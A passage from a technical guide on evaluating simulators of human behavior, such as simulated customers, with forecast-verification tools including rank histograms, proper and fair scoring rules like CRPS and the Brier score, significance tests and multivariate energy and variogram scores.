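The ratio is convenient for comparing many simulators, but it cannot detect whether the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose pedestrians at a corner end up about 3 meters to the left or right, equally often, and a simulator predicts a normal distribution centered straight ahead with a standard deviation of 3 meters. Its ratio is 1, but the real outcomes lie at about the 16th and 84th percentiles of the samples, one standard deviation from the center, so the rank histogram has two tall bars and almost nothing elsewhere.

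Bias also lowers the ratio. A simulator with the right spread whose values are all half a standard deviation too high has a ratio of about 0.89 when K is large. Similarly, *GenCast* (2023), which presents another machine-learned weather ensemble, treats U shapes and domes in rank histograms as signs of wrong spread only when bias is relatively small. A tester can subtract the average bias before calculating the ratio, but that does not remove biases that differ between cases.

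### How a bad simulator can produce a flat chart

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) describes the main pitfalls, including that errors can cancel. Gneiting and colleagues gave a numerical example in which a hypothetical master forecaster assigns each job at random to one of three students. The first student's predictions are half a standard deviation too high, the second's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centered correctly but have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

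| Student | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too high | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Too low | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Too spread out | 4.8% | 25.8% | 4.8% |
| All three pooled | 10.1% | 20.4% | 10.1% |

The two opposite slopes average to a shallow U, which the dome from the last student nearly cancels. The share of outcomes below any percentile of the predictions is always within 0.32 percentage points of the correct value. No realistic number of cases would reveal such a small difference, even though every prediction is wrong. A simulator of customers could also produce a nearly flat histogram if it overestimated the patience of some groups and underestimated that of others.

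A U shape can also come from *conditional bias*, a bias whose direction depends on the case. Suppose a simulator has exactly the right spread but makes first-time callers' messages one standard deviation too long and repeat callers' messages one standard deviation too short, with equal numbers of each. About 20% of outcomes then fall in the lowest tenth and 20% in the highest, and the spread-error ratio is about 0.71. A developer who responded by making the samples more varied would flatten the chart but leave both biases in place.

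Dirkson and Buehner found a subtler version, in which the right correction is to make the samples *less* varied. It arises when a simulator exaggerates differences between cases. A simulator of people might predict that slightly patient people are very patient and slightly impatient people are very impatient. In Dirkson and Buehner's example, the real outcomes have variance 1 over all cases and the simulator's samples have variance 4. The correlation between a sample and the outcome is 0.9, the same as between two samples for the same case.

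The samples within a case have variance 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4. The expected squared error is about 1, so the ratio is about 0.64 and the chart is U-shaped. Both results suggest underdispersion, but halving each sample's distance from the overall average, which makes the simulator correct, reduces the variance within a case from 0.4 to 0.1. Adding random noise to the samples would bring the ratio to 1 and flatten the chart but leave the exaggeration in place.

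Dirkson and Buehner found a similar problem in real five-day temperature forecasts for part of the southeastern United States. The Canadian ensemble's temperatures varied too much over a two-month period, yet after they removed the average bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat.

They recommend checking separately whether samples and outcomes have the same mean and the same variance over all cases, and whether a sample correlates with the outcome as strongly as with another sample. These checks need only one outcome per case. The variance check would expose the exaggerating simulator, whose samples have four times the variance of the outcomes. But the checks can miss errors that cancel between groups, so a tester also needs to look at each group separately.

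### Separate charts for separate groups

Making a separate chart for each group of cases, called *stratification*, undoes much of this cancellation. In the example of the callers' message lengths, the U-shaped chart separates into two charts that slope in opposite directions, so the developer can tell that the spread was not the problem. To stratify the predictions of Hamill's forecaster, a tester would have to know which student made each one.

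The groups must not depend on the outcome. Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, show that grouping cases by what happened gives clearly uneven histograms even for calibrated forecasts. If a tester looks only at the customers who wrote the longest complaints, most of those complaints will rank high in length among their simulated counterparts, because they were selected for being long.

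Sorting cases by the forecast is legitimate, but Bellier and colleagues warn that it can create artifacts. Suppose all cases are alike, the simulator is perfect, and the tester draws ten samples per case from the same normal distribution as the outcomes. In about half the cases, the ensemble mean happens to be above the true mean, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The outcomes in those cases are not shifted upward, so they tend to rank too low and their histogram slopes.

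To avoid this, the tester can group cases by facts known in advance, such as whether the customer has called before. To group cases by the simulator's own predictions, the tester can draw one set of samples to sort the cases and a fresh set to compute the ranks.

Each extra group leaves fewer cases per chart and adds another chance of a false alarm. A perfect simulator tested on 20 independent groups at the 5% level will fail one on average. It is better to choose, before looking at the results, a few groups that matter for the simulator's use.

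### Careless answers and other observation error

The recorded outcome may differ from what the person thought or did. Some survey respondents click at random, and transcribers sometimes mishear calls. These errors add variation that the simulator's samples don't have.

In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability* (2002), Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues ran an artificial weather system in which they knew the truth and the ensemble's spread was perfect. Adding a little noise to the 60,000 recorded outcomes gave the rank histogram a strong U shape. Adding the same amount of noise to the ensemble members made it flat again.

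They then compared three-day forecasts of ocean waves with readings from buoys. More than 25% of the readings fell in the two end ranks, compared with about 4% expected from a reliable 51-member ensemble. After they added an estimate of the buoys' error to the forecasts, the share fell below 10%, so most of the apparent shortage of spread came from errors in the buoy readings.

Careless answers could have a similar effect in a survey. Suppose 10% of people click at random on a scale from 0 to 100, and a simulator is calibrated for everyone else. If the simulator draws ten samples per case and they lie close together, nearly all the careless answers fall outside the samples' range, and the share of all outcomes outside it rises from 18% to about 26%.

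The equivalent correction is to replace a random 10% of the samples with random clicks. The tester should estimate that rate separately, perhaps from questions with one obviously correct answer, because choosing whatever rate flattens the histogram would hide real underdispersion. If the simulator is supposed to reproduce how people fill in surveys, including their mistakes, random clicking is part of the behavior and the tester should not change the samples.

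### How flat is flat enough?

With 200 independent cases and ten bars, each bar of a perfect simulator's rank histogram averages 20 cases. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, so chance alone can plausibly produce a bar of 13 next to one of 27.

People are poor judges of whether a rank histogram is uniform. In *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, Heinrich (2020) had more than 15 statisticians at a Norwegian research institute label 432 histograms as uniform or not, then used the labels to estimate how uneven a histogram can be before a typical statistician rejects it. By that standard, someone looking at 100 cases in nine bars would wrongly reject a perfect forecaster about a third of the time. With five bars, the risk falls to around 5%.

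Heinrich recommends at most about ten bars, and five or fewer when there are under 100 cases. Two bars are never enough, because a U shape and a dome both look flat when each half of the chart becomes one bar. If the K + 1 ranks don't divide evenly among the bars, the tester can convert each rank r to (r − 1 + U)/(K + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and sort the results into any number of bars of equal width. Choosing K = 19 avoids the problem, since 20 ranks divide evenly into five or ten bars.

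A formal test is safer than judging the histogram by eye. The usual one is Pearson's chi-square test, which sums (count − expected count)²/expected count over the bars. With ten bars, a perfect simulator scores above 16.9 only about 5% of the time. The simulator with half the correct standard deviation would score around 130 or more on 200 cases.

Milder errors are much harder to find. If the simulator's standard deviation is 0.9 instead of 1, about 25% of outcomes fall in the lowest and highest tenths of its distribution. In 200 cases, that means 50 outcomes where a tester expects 40, give or take 6. Even with a test restricted to those two tenths, the tester would need about 550 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the excess. Passing with 100 cases therefore rules out only large errors of spread.

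The chi-square test also ignores the order of the bars, so it gives the same result for a clear U and for the same bars shuffled. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) describes tests specifically for a slope or a U. These usually detect those faults better than the chi-square test does, but the tester has to choose the shape before seeing the chart.

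Some researchers report the *reliability index* instead, which adds up how far each bar's share of the cases is from the expected share. It is 0 for an exactly flat chart, but even a perfect simulator averages about 0.17 with 200 cases in ten bars. This average depends on the number of cases and bars, so an index is hard to interpret without them.

### Several cases from the same person

All these calculations require independent cases. Suppose the 200 cases are ten conversations with each of 20 customers, and the simulator knows nothing about the individual customers. A long-winded customer will rank high in most of their conversations, and a terse one will rank low. The expected chart can still be flat, but a few unusual customers can tilt the observed one.

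When each person contributes m cases, the variance of a bar's count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same person in whether they fall in that bar. With ten cases per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A bar's count then has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 8, and the 200 conversations estimate it about as precisely as 54 independent ones would.

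Ignoring the dependence between forecasts leads to false alarms. Bröcker simulated an ensemble that was reliable by construction, with 100 forecasts made ten steps ahead, so neighboring forecasts shared much of the same unpredictable future. The ordinary chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.0019, normally strong evidence against the ensemble. A version of the test that allows for the dependence gave 0.72.

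Correlation between successive days can also give a perfectly reliable forecast a rank histogram with a pronounced slope, as Marzban, Wang and colleagues show in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*. For real weather data, they estimate the uncertainty of each bar with a *block bootstrap*. They repeatedly build new datasets by drawing whole seasons at random, with replacement, and measure how much the bars change.

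For data on people, the natural block to resample is a person. The tester draws 20 customers with replacement from the original 20, keeps all ten conversations of each, redraws the chart, and repeats this about a thousand times. With only 20 people the result is rough, and recruiting more people would help more than recording more conversations with the same ones. If everyone answers the same few survey questions, the shared questions add dependence that resampling people does not capture.

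Bröcker proves that the ranks are nevertheless independent if each forecast uses everything that happened up to that point, including the previous outcome, and is correct given that information. A simulator that predicts a customer's next message from the real conversation so far has this information, so its ranks from successive messages can go into an ordinary chi-square test. If the test includes the customer's earlier conversations, the simulator must receive those too. If the ranks are still correlated, for instance because a customer whose last message was longer than predicted tends to write another that is longer than predicted, the simulator is not making proper use of the information it was given.

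## Scoring a simulator's whole distribution

A flat rank histogram does not show that a simulator's predictions are informative. Both the baseline distribution and a simulator whose errors cancel between groups can produce one. To rank simulators, testers use a *scoring rule*, which assigns a number to each case based on the predictive distribution and the actual outcome. The simulator with the best average over many cases ranks first. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

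### Proper scoring rules

Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question and nothing known in advance distinguishes them from the rest. The table shows the average scores of three simulators under four scoring methods.

| Predicted chance of yes | Accuracy | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (correct) | 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
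| 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

All three simulators have the same accuracy. Absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), ranks them in exactly the wrong order. The Brier score squares that distance, which puts the correct simulator first. The average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for the correct simulator and 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 for the one that is certain of yes.

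The Brier and logarithmic scores are *proper*. A scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, where S(P, Q) is the average score of a simulator that predicts the distribution P when outcomes come from the distribution Q. This means no prediction beats the true distribution on average. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a worse average score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

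*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that propriety matters even though a simulator has no motive to cheat, because people also use scores to choose a model's settings. A developer who keeps whichever version has the lowest absolute error will unintentionally end up with overconfident simulators.

Proper scores work with one outcome per case because the unknown part of the score is the same for every simulator. If q is the true probability of yes in some case and p is the simulator's, the Brier score averages (q − p)² + q(1 − q), as explained earlier. Subtracting one simulator's average score from another's cancels the second term, so the tester gets the difference between their squared errors without knowing q for any case. In the table, this difference is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is (1.0 − 0.7)².

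Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that, when each case has one outcome, a simulator's expected average under a strictly proper score is lowest only if it predicts the correct distribution given the information it receives in essentially every case.

This is true of expected scores, but the correct simulator often scores worse on individual cases. The simulator that was certain of yes scores better whenever someone says yes, which happens 70% of the time. With ten people, the overconfident simulator still has the better average about 15% of the time. With 100 people, the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

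### Three scores and what they require

The *logarithmic score* is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability (or, for continuous outcomes, the density) that the simulator gave to what happened. It ignores how the simulator distributed the remaining probability. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is essentially the only proper score that does so. This is why it is the usual training loss for language models, since a score that used the rest of the distribution would require an infeasible sum over every text the model might have written.

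A tester who can read a customer simulator's word probabilities can calculate its logarithmic score on a real customer's message. But the score depends on the customer's wording as well as their behavior. A simulator might correctly predict that a customer will argue and still score badly because it gave that customer's phrasing a low probability.

If the simulator gave the outcome a probability of zero, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the average over all cases. This makes the score hard to use when probabilities are estimated from samples. Ten samples will all miss a behavior with a 5% probability about 60% of the time, and if the customer then does it, even a perfect simulator gets an infinite score. Testers can set a minimum probability for every outcome, but the ranking of simulators may then depend on the minimum they choose.

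For numerical outcomes, evaluators can fit a smooth curve to the samples. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) examines this approach with normal curves. It finds that larger ensembles get systematically better scores and derives a correction for this effect.

The *Brier score* for several categories is Σ(pⱼ − oⱼ)², where pⱼ is the predicted probability of category j and oⱼ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, this score is twice the simpler version in the table. A tester can estimate each pⱼ from the share of the simulator's samples that fall in category j. In the earlier example of refused refunds, where 60% of customers accept, 25% argue and 15% leave, a perfect simulator averages 0.555 and one that always accepts averages 0.80. Checking one sampled reply against the record had wrongly ranked the simulator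 that always accepts above the perfect one.

The Brier score is never more than 2, even when the outcome had a predicted probability of zero. This makes it stable but not very sensitive when a simulator omits rare outcomes. If 2% of customers threaten legal action and a simulator assigns that 2% to "accepts" instead, its average Brier score rises by only 0.0008.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is for numbers. Let F(x) be the simulator's probability of an outcome at or below x. Then

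CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the real outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. This is a Brier score for the question "is the outcome at most x?", added up over every x. The same quantity has a second form that suits samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the simulator and E is the average over such draws. The first term is the typical distance between a sample and the outcome, and the second subtracts half the typical distance between two samples. If the simulator always gives the same number, the second term is zero and CRPS is the ordinary absolute error, so, as *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) notes, testers can compare distributions and single guesses on one scale. For an outcome that the simulator ruled out, the penalty depends on the distance. A near miss costs little.

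Suppose a person rates a service 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and five samples from a simulator are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6.

1. The distances from the samples to the outcome are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.6.
2. The ten pairs of samples have distances that add up to 14. Counting each pair in both orders, and each sample with itself, gives 28 over 25 combinations, or 1.12.
3. CRPS is 1.6 − ½ × 1.12 = 1.04.

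The first formula gives the same answer. The simulator's shares at or below 3, 4 and 5 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. All three should have been 0, so the score is the sum of their squares, 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.04. A simulator that always answered 4 would score 2. The calculation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which may not be how people use the scale.

Software for these calculations is widely available, including the R package that *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes. The later discussion of conversations covers extensions of CRPS to outcomes with several parts, such as the energy and variogram scores.

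### Why few samples favor overconfidence

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives an example of how a proper score can favor the worse forecaster when forecasts are samples. An event has a probability of 1/4, and each forecast is a single sample, yes or no. A forecaster who draws from the correct distribution gets an average Brier score of 3/8, while one who always says no gets a better (lower) score of 1/4. The Brier score is proper for probabilities, but here it scores one random draw as a forecast of 0% or 100%.

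More samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. For a simulator with the correct distribution, the expected CRPS of K samples is 1 + 1/K times the score of the full distribution, so ten samples inflate the score by 10%. In general, the excess is E|X − X′|/(2K), which grows with the simulator's spread. If two simulators get the same number of samples, the one with less spread therefore still has an advantage. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) likewise points out that comparing weather ensembles of equal size is not necessarily fair.

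Ferro calculated how large the advantage is when outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator with the best expected CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.38 with two samples, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.83 for ten samples and 0.91 for twenty. Simulators of people may well be underdispersed already, so this bias could hide the fault a tester is looking for.

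The *fair* version of CRPS removes it by leaving out the comparison of each sample with itself:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2K(K − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The only change is that K(K − 1) replaces K² in the second term. For the five ratings above, this raises the average distance between samples to 28/20 = 1.4 and lowers the score from 1.04 to 0.90. A score is fair if its average over both the samples and the outcome is best when the samples come from the outcome's distribution. The table shows the effect in the normal example.

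| Simulator's standard deviation | CRPS, 4 samples | CRPS, 10 samples | Fair CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| 0.8 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.705 | 0.621 | 0.564 |

With four samples, the ordinary score ranks the correct simulator last, behind one with half the correct spread. With ten, a simulator with 80% of the correct spread still ranks first. The expected fair score is the same for any number of samples, as long as there are at least two.

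The Brier score for categories also has a fair version. If i of K samples fall in a category, the tester subtracts i(K − i)/(K²(K − 1)) from that category's term. Suppose six of ten simulated customers accept a refusal, three argue and one leaves, and the real customer argues. The ordinary score is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, and the fair score is 0.80.

Under a fair score for a yes-or-no outcome, an ensemble with one wrong sample gets the same score as an ensemble with none. Ferro shows that this is unavoidable, because otherwise a forecaster could gain by never producing a rare outcome.

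A useful fair score needs more than one sample per case, so a tester who generates only one simulated conversation for each real one cannot use one. The samples must also be independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) starts with already reliable ensembles and adjusts their members jointly to get the best fair CRPS. With three members, the best-scoring adjustment more than doubles each member's distance from the ensemble mean. Simulated customers that a language model lists in a single answer are not independent either, so the fair score could likewise favor too much variety among them.

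The correction often changes little. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered the scores by about 5% and usually left the order the same. The correction is also not always the right choice. The documentation of the Python package scoringrules, *Ensemble forecasts*, uses the ordinary version by default because people who make decisions have only the samples to work with. If a company will always test its agent on the same ten simulated customers per case, the ordinary score describes those ten, while the fair score describes the simulator that produced them.

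### Skill relative to the baseline

A CRPS of 0.9 or a Brier score of 0.15 means little alone, because it depends on how predictable people are in that situation. A *skill score* compares the simulator with a reference, usually the baseline distribution:

skill = 1 − (simulator's average score) / (reference's average score)

A skill of 0 means the simulator does as well as the reference, and a negative skill means it does worse. In the earlier example, 90% of first-time callers and 30% of repeat callers accept a refusal, with equal numbers of each. The reference predicts 60% for everyone and has a Brier score of 0.24. Predicting the correct probability for each group gives 0.09 for first-time callers and 0.21 for repeat callers, or 0.15 overall. The skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24, or 37.5%. No simulator can do better if its only information is whether someone has called before, so a skill far below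 100% does not by itself show that a simulator is faulty.

Testers should estimate the baseline from other data, since frequencies taken from the test cases would give it information that the simulator did not have. If the simulator provides samples and the baseline provides exact probabilities, they should also use fair scores, so that the simulator isn't penalized for sampling error that the baseline doesn't have.

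Dividing the simulator's score by the baseline's for each case and then averaging the ratios, rather than averaging the scores first, means the result is no longer a proper score. A 60% baseline has a Brier score of 0.16 for a customer who accepts and 0.36 for one who does not, so the division gives more than twice as much weight to customers who accept. For a group whose true rate is 60%, the prediction that scores best is then 77%.

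The reference can also be a small amount of real data. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models to state distributions for 178 statistics, such as the average salary in a certain kind of job, and compared their CRPS with that of an estimate based on five real records. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about the same as the five-record estimate on company finance, 1.17 times as high on health, and 2.42 times as high on salaries. A developer could similarly measure how many real customers it would take to predict the next one as well as a simulator does.

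### Testing the difference between two simulators

To compare two simulators, a tester should score both on the same cases and analyze the difference between their scores in each case. Some people are hard for any simulator to predict, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation this causes in both.

Suppose the true probability of yes is 70% in every case, and simulator A predicts 70% while simulator B predicts 80%. B's average Brier score is only 0.01 worse. If the tester scores both simulators on the same cases, the difference between their scores in a single case has a standard deviation of 0.092, so about 660 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the average difference at the 5% level. If the tester used separate cases for the two simulators, each would need about 8,600.

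The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). Its statistic is

t = √n · d̄ / σ̂,

where d̄ is the average difference over n cases and σ̂ is an estimate of the standard deviation of the differences that allows for correlation between them. If the simulators are equally good, t is outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time in large samples. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic. It works with any of the scores above.

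The original test was for forecasts made one after another, where neighboring errors are correlated. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard estimates of σ̂, which account for correlations between nearby times. In data on people, the correlation is mainly between cases from the same person. The simplest solution is to average the differences for each person and run a t-test on those averages. A tester can also resample whole people, as with rank histograms, and check whether the middle 95% of the resampled average differences includes zero. If each person contributes ten cases and the differences have a correlation of 0.1 within a person, the number of cases required in the example rises from 660 to about 1,250.

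A significant result applies only to the two simulators as the tester ran them. In a later essay, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold objects that economists had used the test to compare models, when it was meant to compare forecasts. Similarly, showing that one prompted simulator beats another does not show that its prompting method is better in general.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If an event's true probability is 70%, the Brier score ranks a prediction of 90% above one of 45% (0.250 against 0.273, where lower is better), while the logarithmic score ranks 45% above 90% (0.74 against 0.76). A tester should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, according to which errors matter for the simulator's use.

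### The same score from different faults

Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number, so they do not show what is wrong with a simulator. Suppose the outcomes for each case are normally distributed around that case's own center, with a standard deviation of 1. The four simulators below all have an expected CRPS of 0.610, while the correct simulator scores 0.564.

| Fault | Rank histogram |
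| --- | --- |
| Half the correct standard deviation | U |
| 1.66 times the correct standard deviation | dome |
| Values 0.40 standard deviations too high | slope |
| Calibrated, but lacks information that would explain an additional standard deviation of 0.41 | flat |

The first simulator needs more varied samples, the second needs less varied ones, and the fourth needs more information about each person. A developer who had only the score might make the samples more varied in every case, which would help only the first simulator. Histograms distinguish the first three faults, and splitting the score into reliability and resolution, discussed later, helps identify the fourth.

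### Why scoring only surprising cases goes wrong

Lerch and colleagues show that scoring forecasts only on cases with unusual outcomes can make a terrible forecaster look best, a problem they call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Testers run into it when they want to know how a simulator does when people behave unusually, and so score only the conversations in which the customer became furious or left.

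In their experiment, each case has a center μ, which varies across cases with variance 1/3, and the outcome adds noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster predicts the baseline distribution for every case. The "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to every prediction, although outcomes overall have a standard deviation of only 1. The researchers scored the forecasters on 10,000 cases, then on only the cases with outcomes above 1.64, which are the highest 5%.

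| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases, because selecting only those cases removed nearly all the ones in which its exaggeration was wrong. The logarithmic score gives the same reversal. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but human behavior often is not.

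In general, if a tester weights each case by a function w(y) of its outcome, the best-scoring prediction is proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than equal to the true distribution g(y). Balancing a test set so that each category appears equally often, a common practice in AI evaluation, weights cases in this way. If the test set has equal numbers of customers who accept, argue and leave, the best-scoring simulator gives each reaction a probability of one third, which for leaving is more than twice the real rate of 15%.

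A tester can avoid the problem by using facts known in advance, such as a history of complaints, to choose cases. If the test set is already balanced, dividing each case's score by its probability of being selected restores the correct ranking on average.

For numerical outcomes, the threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column emphasizes extremes and remains proper. It multiplies the CRPS integrand by a weight w(x), which here is 1 for x ≥ 1.64 and 0 otherwise. Every case is still scored, so predicting extreme behavior from someone who then behaves normally worsens a simulator's score. The perfect forecaster again ranks first, but only slightly ahead of the baseline.

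Weighting does not necessarily make faults easier to detect. When Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with an incorrect distribution that had heavier tails, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were at least competitive with tests based on weighted scores, even though the fault was partly in the tails.

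## Verifying conversations and other many-part behavior

A simulator can get each part of a conversation right on its own but still combine the parts wrongly. In the invented example below, half of the customers in each group write long messages and 30% complain.

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long messages, complains | 25% | 5% |
| Long messages, doesn't complain | 25% | 45% |
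| Short messages, complains | 5% | 25% |
| Short messages, doesn't complain | 45% | 25% |

Only 5% of the simulated customers complain at length, compared with 25% of the real ones, but separate checks of message length and complaints would find nothing wrong. If the company's agent handles long complaints badly, a test on these simulated customers will mostly miss the problem.

### Reducing a conversation to one number

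To draw a rank histogram of conversations, a tester needs a *pre-rank function*, which turns each conversation into a single number. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) presents an early general framework for multivariate rank histograms. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) show how freely a tester can choose the function in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*.

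The tester applies the same function to the real outcome and to each of the K samples, then ranks the K + 1 results as before. The function may compare a conversation with the others for the same case, as long as the order of the others doesn't affect the result. A correct simulator should again give a flat histogram. Allen and colleagues favor *simple* pre-rank functions, which use one conversation at a time (for example, by counting its turns), because the histograms are easier to interpret.

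Using the same function also means measuring real and simulated conversations in the same way. If people mark the complaints in the real conversations and a language model marks them in the simulated ones, an uneven chart may only reflect differences in how the people and the model mark complaints.

Suppose a tester records three features of one real conversation and four simulated ones. Ranks among the five are in parentheses.

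| Customer | Turns | Clarifying questions | Turn of first complaint | Average rank | Band depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 10 (4) | 4 (4) | 8 (4) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Simulated A | 6 (1) | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Simulated B | 7 (2) | 3 (3) | 6 (3) | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Simulated C | 8 (3) | 1 (2) | 3 (2) | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Simulated D | 14 (5) | 0 (1) | 10 (5) | 3.67 | 0.00 |

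The *average rank* is the mean of a conversation's ranks on the individual features. The real customer ranks fourth of five on each of the three features. That is unremarkable for any one feature, but no simulated customer ranks that high on all three, and the real customer has the highest average rank.

*Band depth* measures how central a conversation is. It is the mean, over all features, of (K + 1 − r)(r − 1), where r is the conversation's rank on a feature. This product is largest in the middle of the ordering and zero at both ends. By this measure, the real customer ranks third of five.

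The *energy-score pre-rank* treats each conversation in turn as the outcome and the rest as the ensemble, then calculates the energy score, which measures how far the outcome lies from the ensemble.

The *dependence pre-rank* measures how alike neighboring parts are, with higher values meaning more alike. The parts must have a meaningful order, as a customer's successive messages do. For message lengths, the pre-rank is −γ/s², where s² is the variance of the lengths within the conversation and γ is half the average squared difference between neighboring lengths. A customer who writes messages of 10, 12, 30 and 32 words gets −0.55. One who writes messages of 10, 30, 12 and 32 words gets −1.85, although the mean and variance are the same.

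### Which faults each chart exposes

The table summarizes the usual patterns in simulations by Allen and colleagues and by Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (*Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, 2013). "Links too weak" means that the parts of a sample are less correlated than the parts of a real outcome.

| Pre-rank | Values too high | Too little spread | Links too weak |
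| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank | too many low ranks | U | U |
| Band depth | too many low ranks | too many low ranks | U |
| Energy score | too many high ranks | too many high ranks | too many high ranks |
| Dependence | flat | flat | too many high ranks |

Average rank is sensitive to links between features because the average varies more when features rise and fall together than when they are unrelated. If the links in the samples are too weak, real outcomes land at the extremes too often, even when each feature's own histogram is flat. Average rank is less sensitive to spread. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues got clear histogram shapes after halving or doubling the standard deviation, but Allen and colleagues saw little change when they altered the variance by 15% to 25%.

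The energy-score pre-rank is useful for formally testing whether anything is wrong, but its chart has nearly the same shape whatever the fault is.

A single chart can miss a flaw in a forecast, as Allen and colleagues found with real five-day forecasts of wind speed at 1,056 points in central Europe. The original ensemble predicted the average wind and its variance over the region fairly well but badly underestimated how similar neighboring points would be. A standard statistical correction then calibrated the forecasts at individual points and made the band-depth histogram nearly flat. The corrected forecasts still underestimated the similarity between neighboring points, but this was visible only in the more specific charts.

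Some charts are redundant. In the wind data, ranking by average rank and ranking by the plain mean of the values gave results with a correlation of 0.95, so the second chart added little. Using several charts also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the simplest safeguard is to divide the significance level by the number of charts.

Allen and colleagues also describe a test that a developer can monitor as real outcomes arrive, without fixing the number of cases in advance. With 19 samples, the real outcome should have a 5% probability of landing at each of the 20 ranks. If earlier cases suggest that the top rank has a probability of 10%, another outcome there multiplies the evidence against the simulator by 10/5, or 2. An outcome at a rank that has been rarer than expected reduces the evidence. The developer rejects the simulator at the 5% level once the product of these factors reaches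 20, or 60 when monitoring three charts.

### Energy and variogram scores

The *energy score* extends CRPS to outcomes with several parts by replacing the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the real outcome and X and X′ are independent samples from the simulator. As with CRPS, lower is better. The tester has to put the features on a common scale first, or message length in words will swamp the number of questions.

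The energy score is strictly proper, so in principle it penalizes wrong links. In practice the penalty can be tiny, which is why *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015) introduced the *variogram score*:

VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

This compares the gap between each pair of parts in the real outcome with their average gap in the simulator's samples. The weights wᵢⱼ set the importance of each pair, and p is usually 0.5 or 1.

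Suppose two normally distributed features have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A simulator that gets both distributions right but generates the features independently has an expected energy score only 0.9% worse than the correct simulator's, while its variogram score with p = 0.5 is 20% worse. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reports a change of similar size, about 25%, when repeating an experiment from which Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that the energy score detects wrong dependence poorly.

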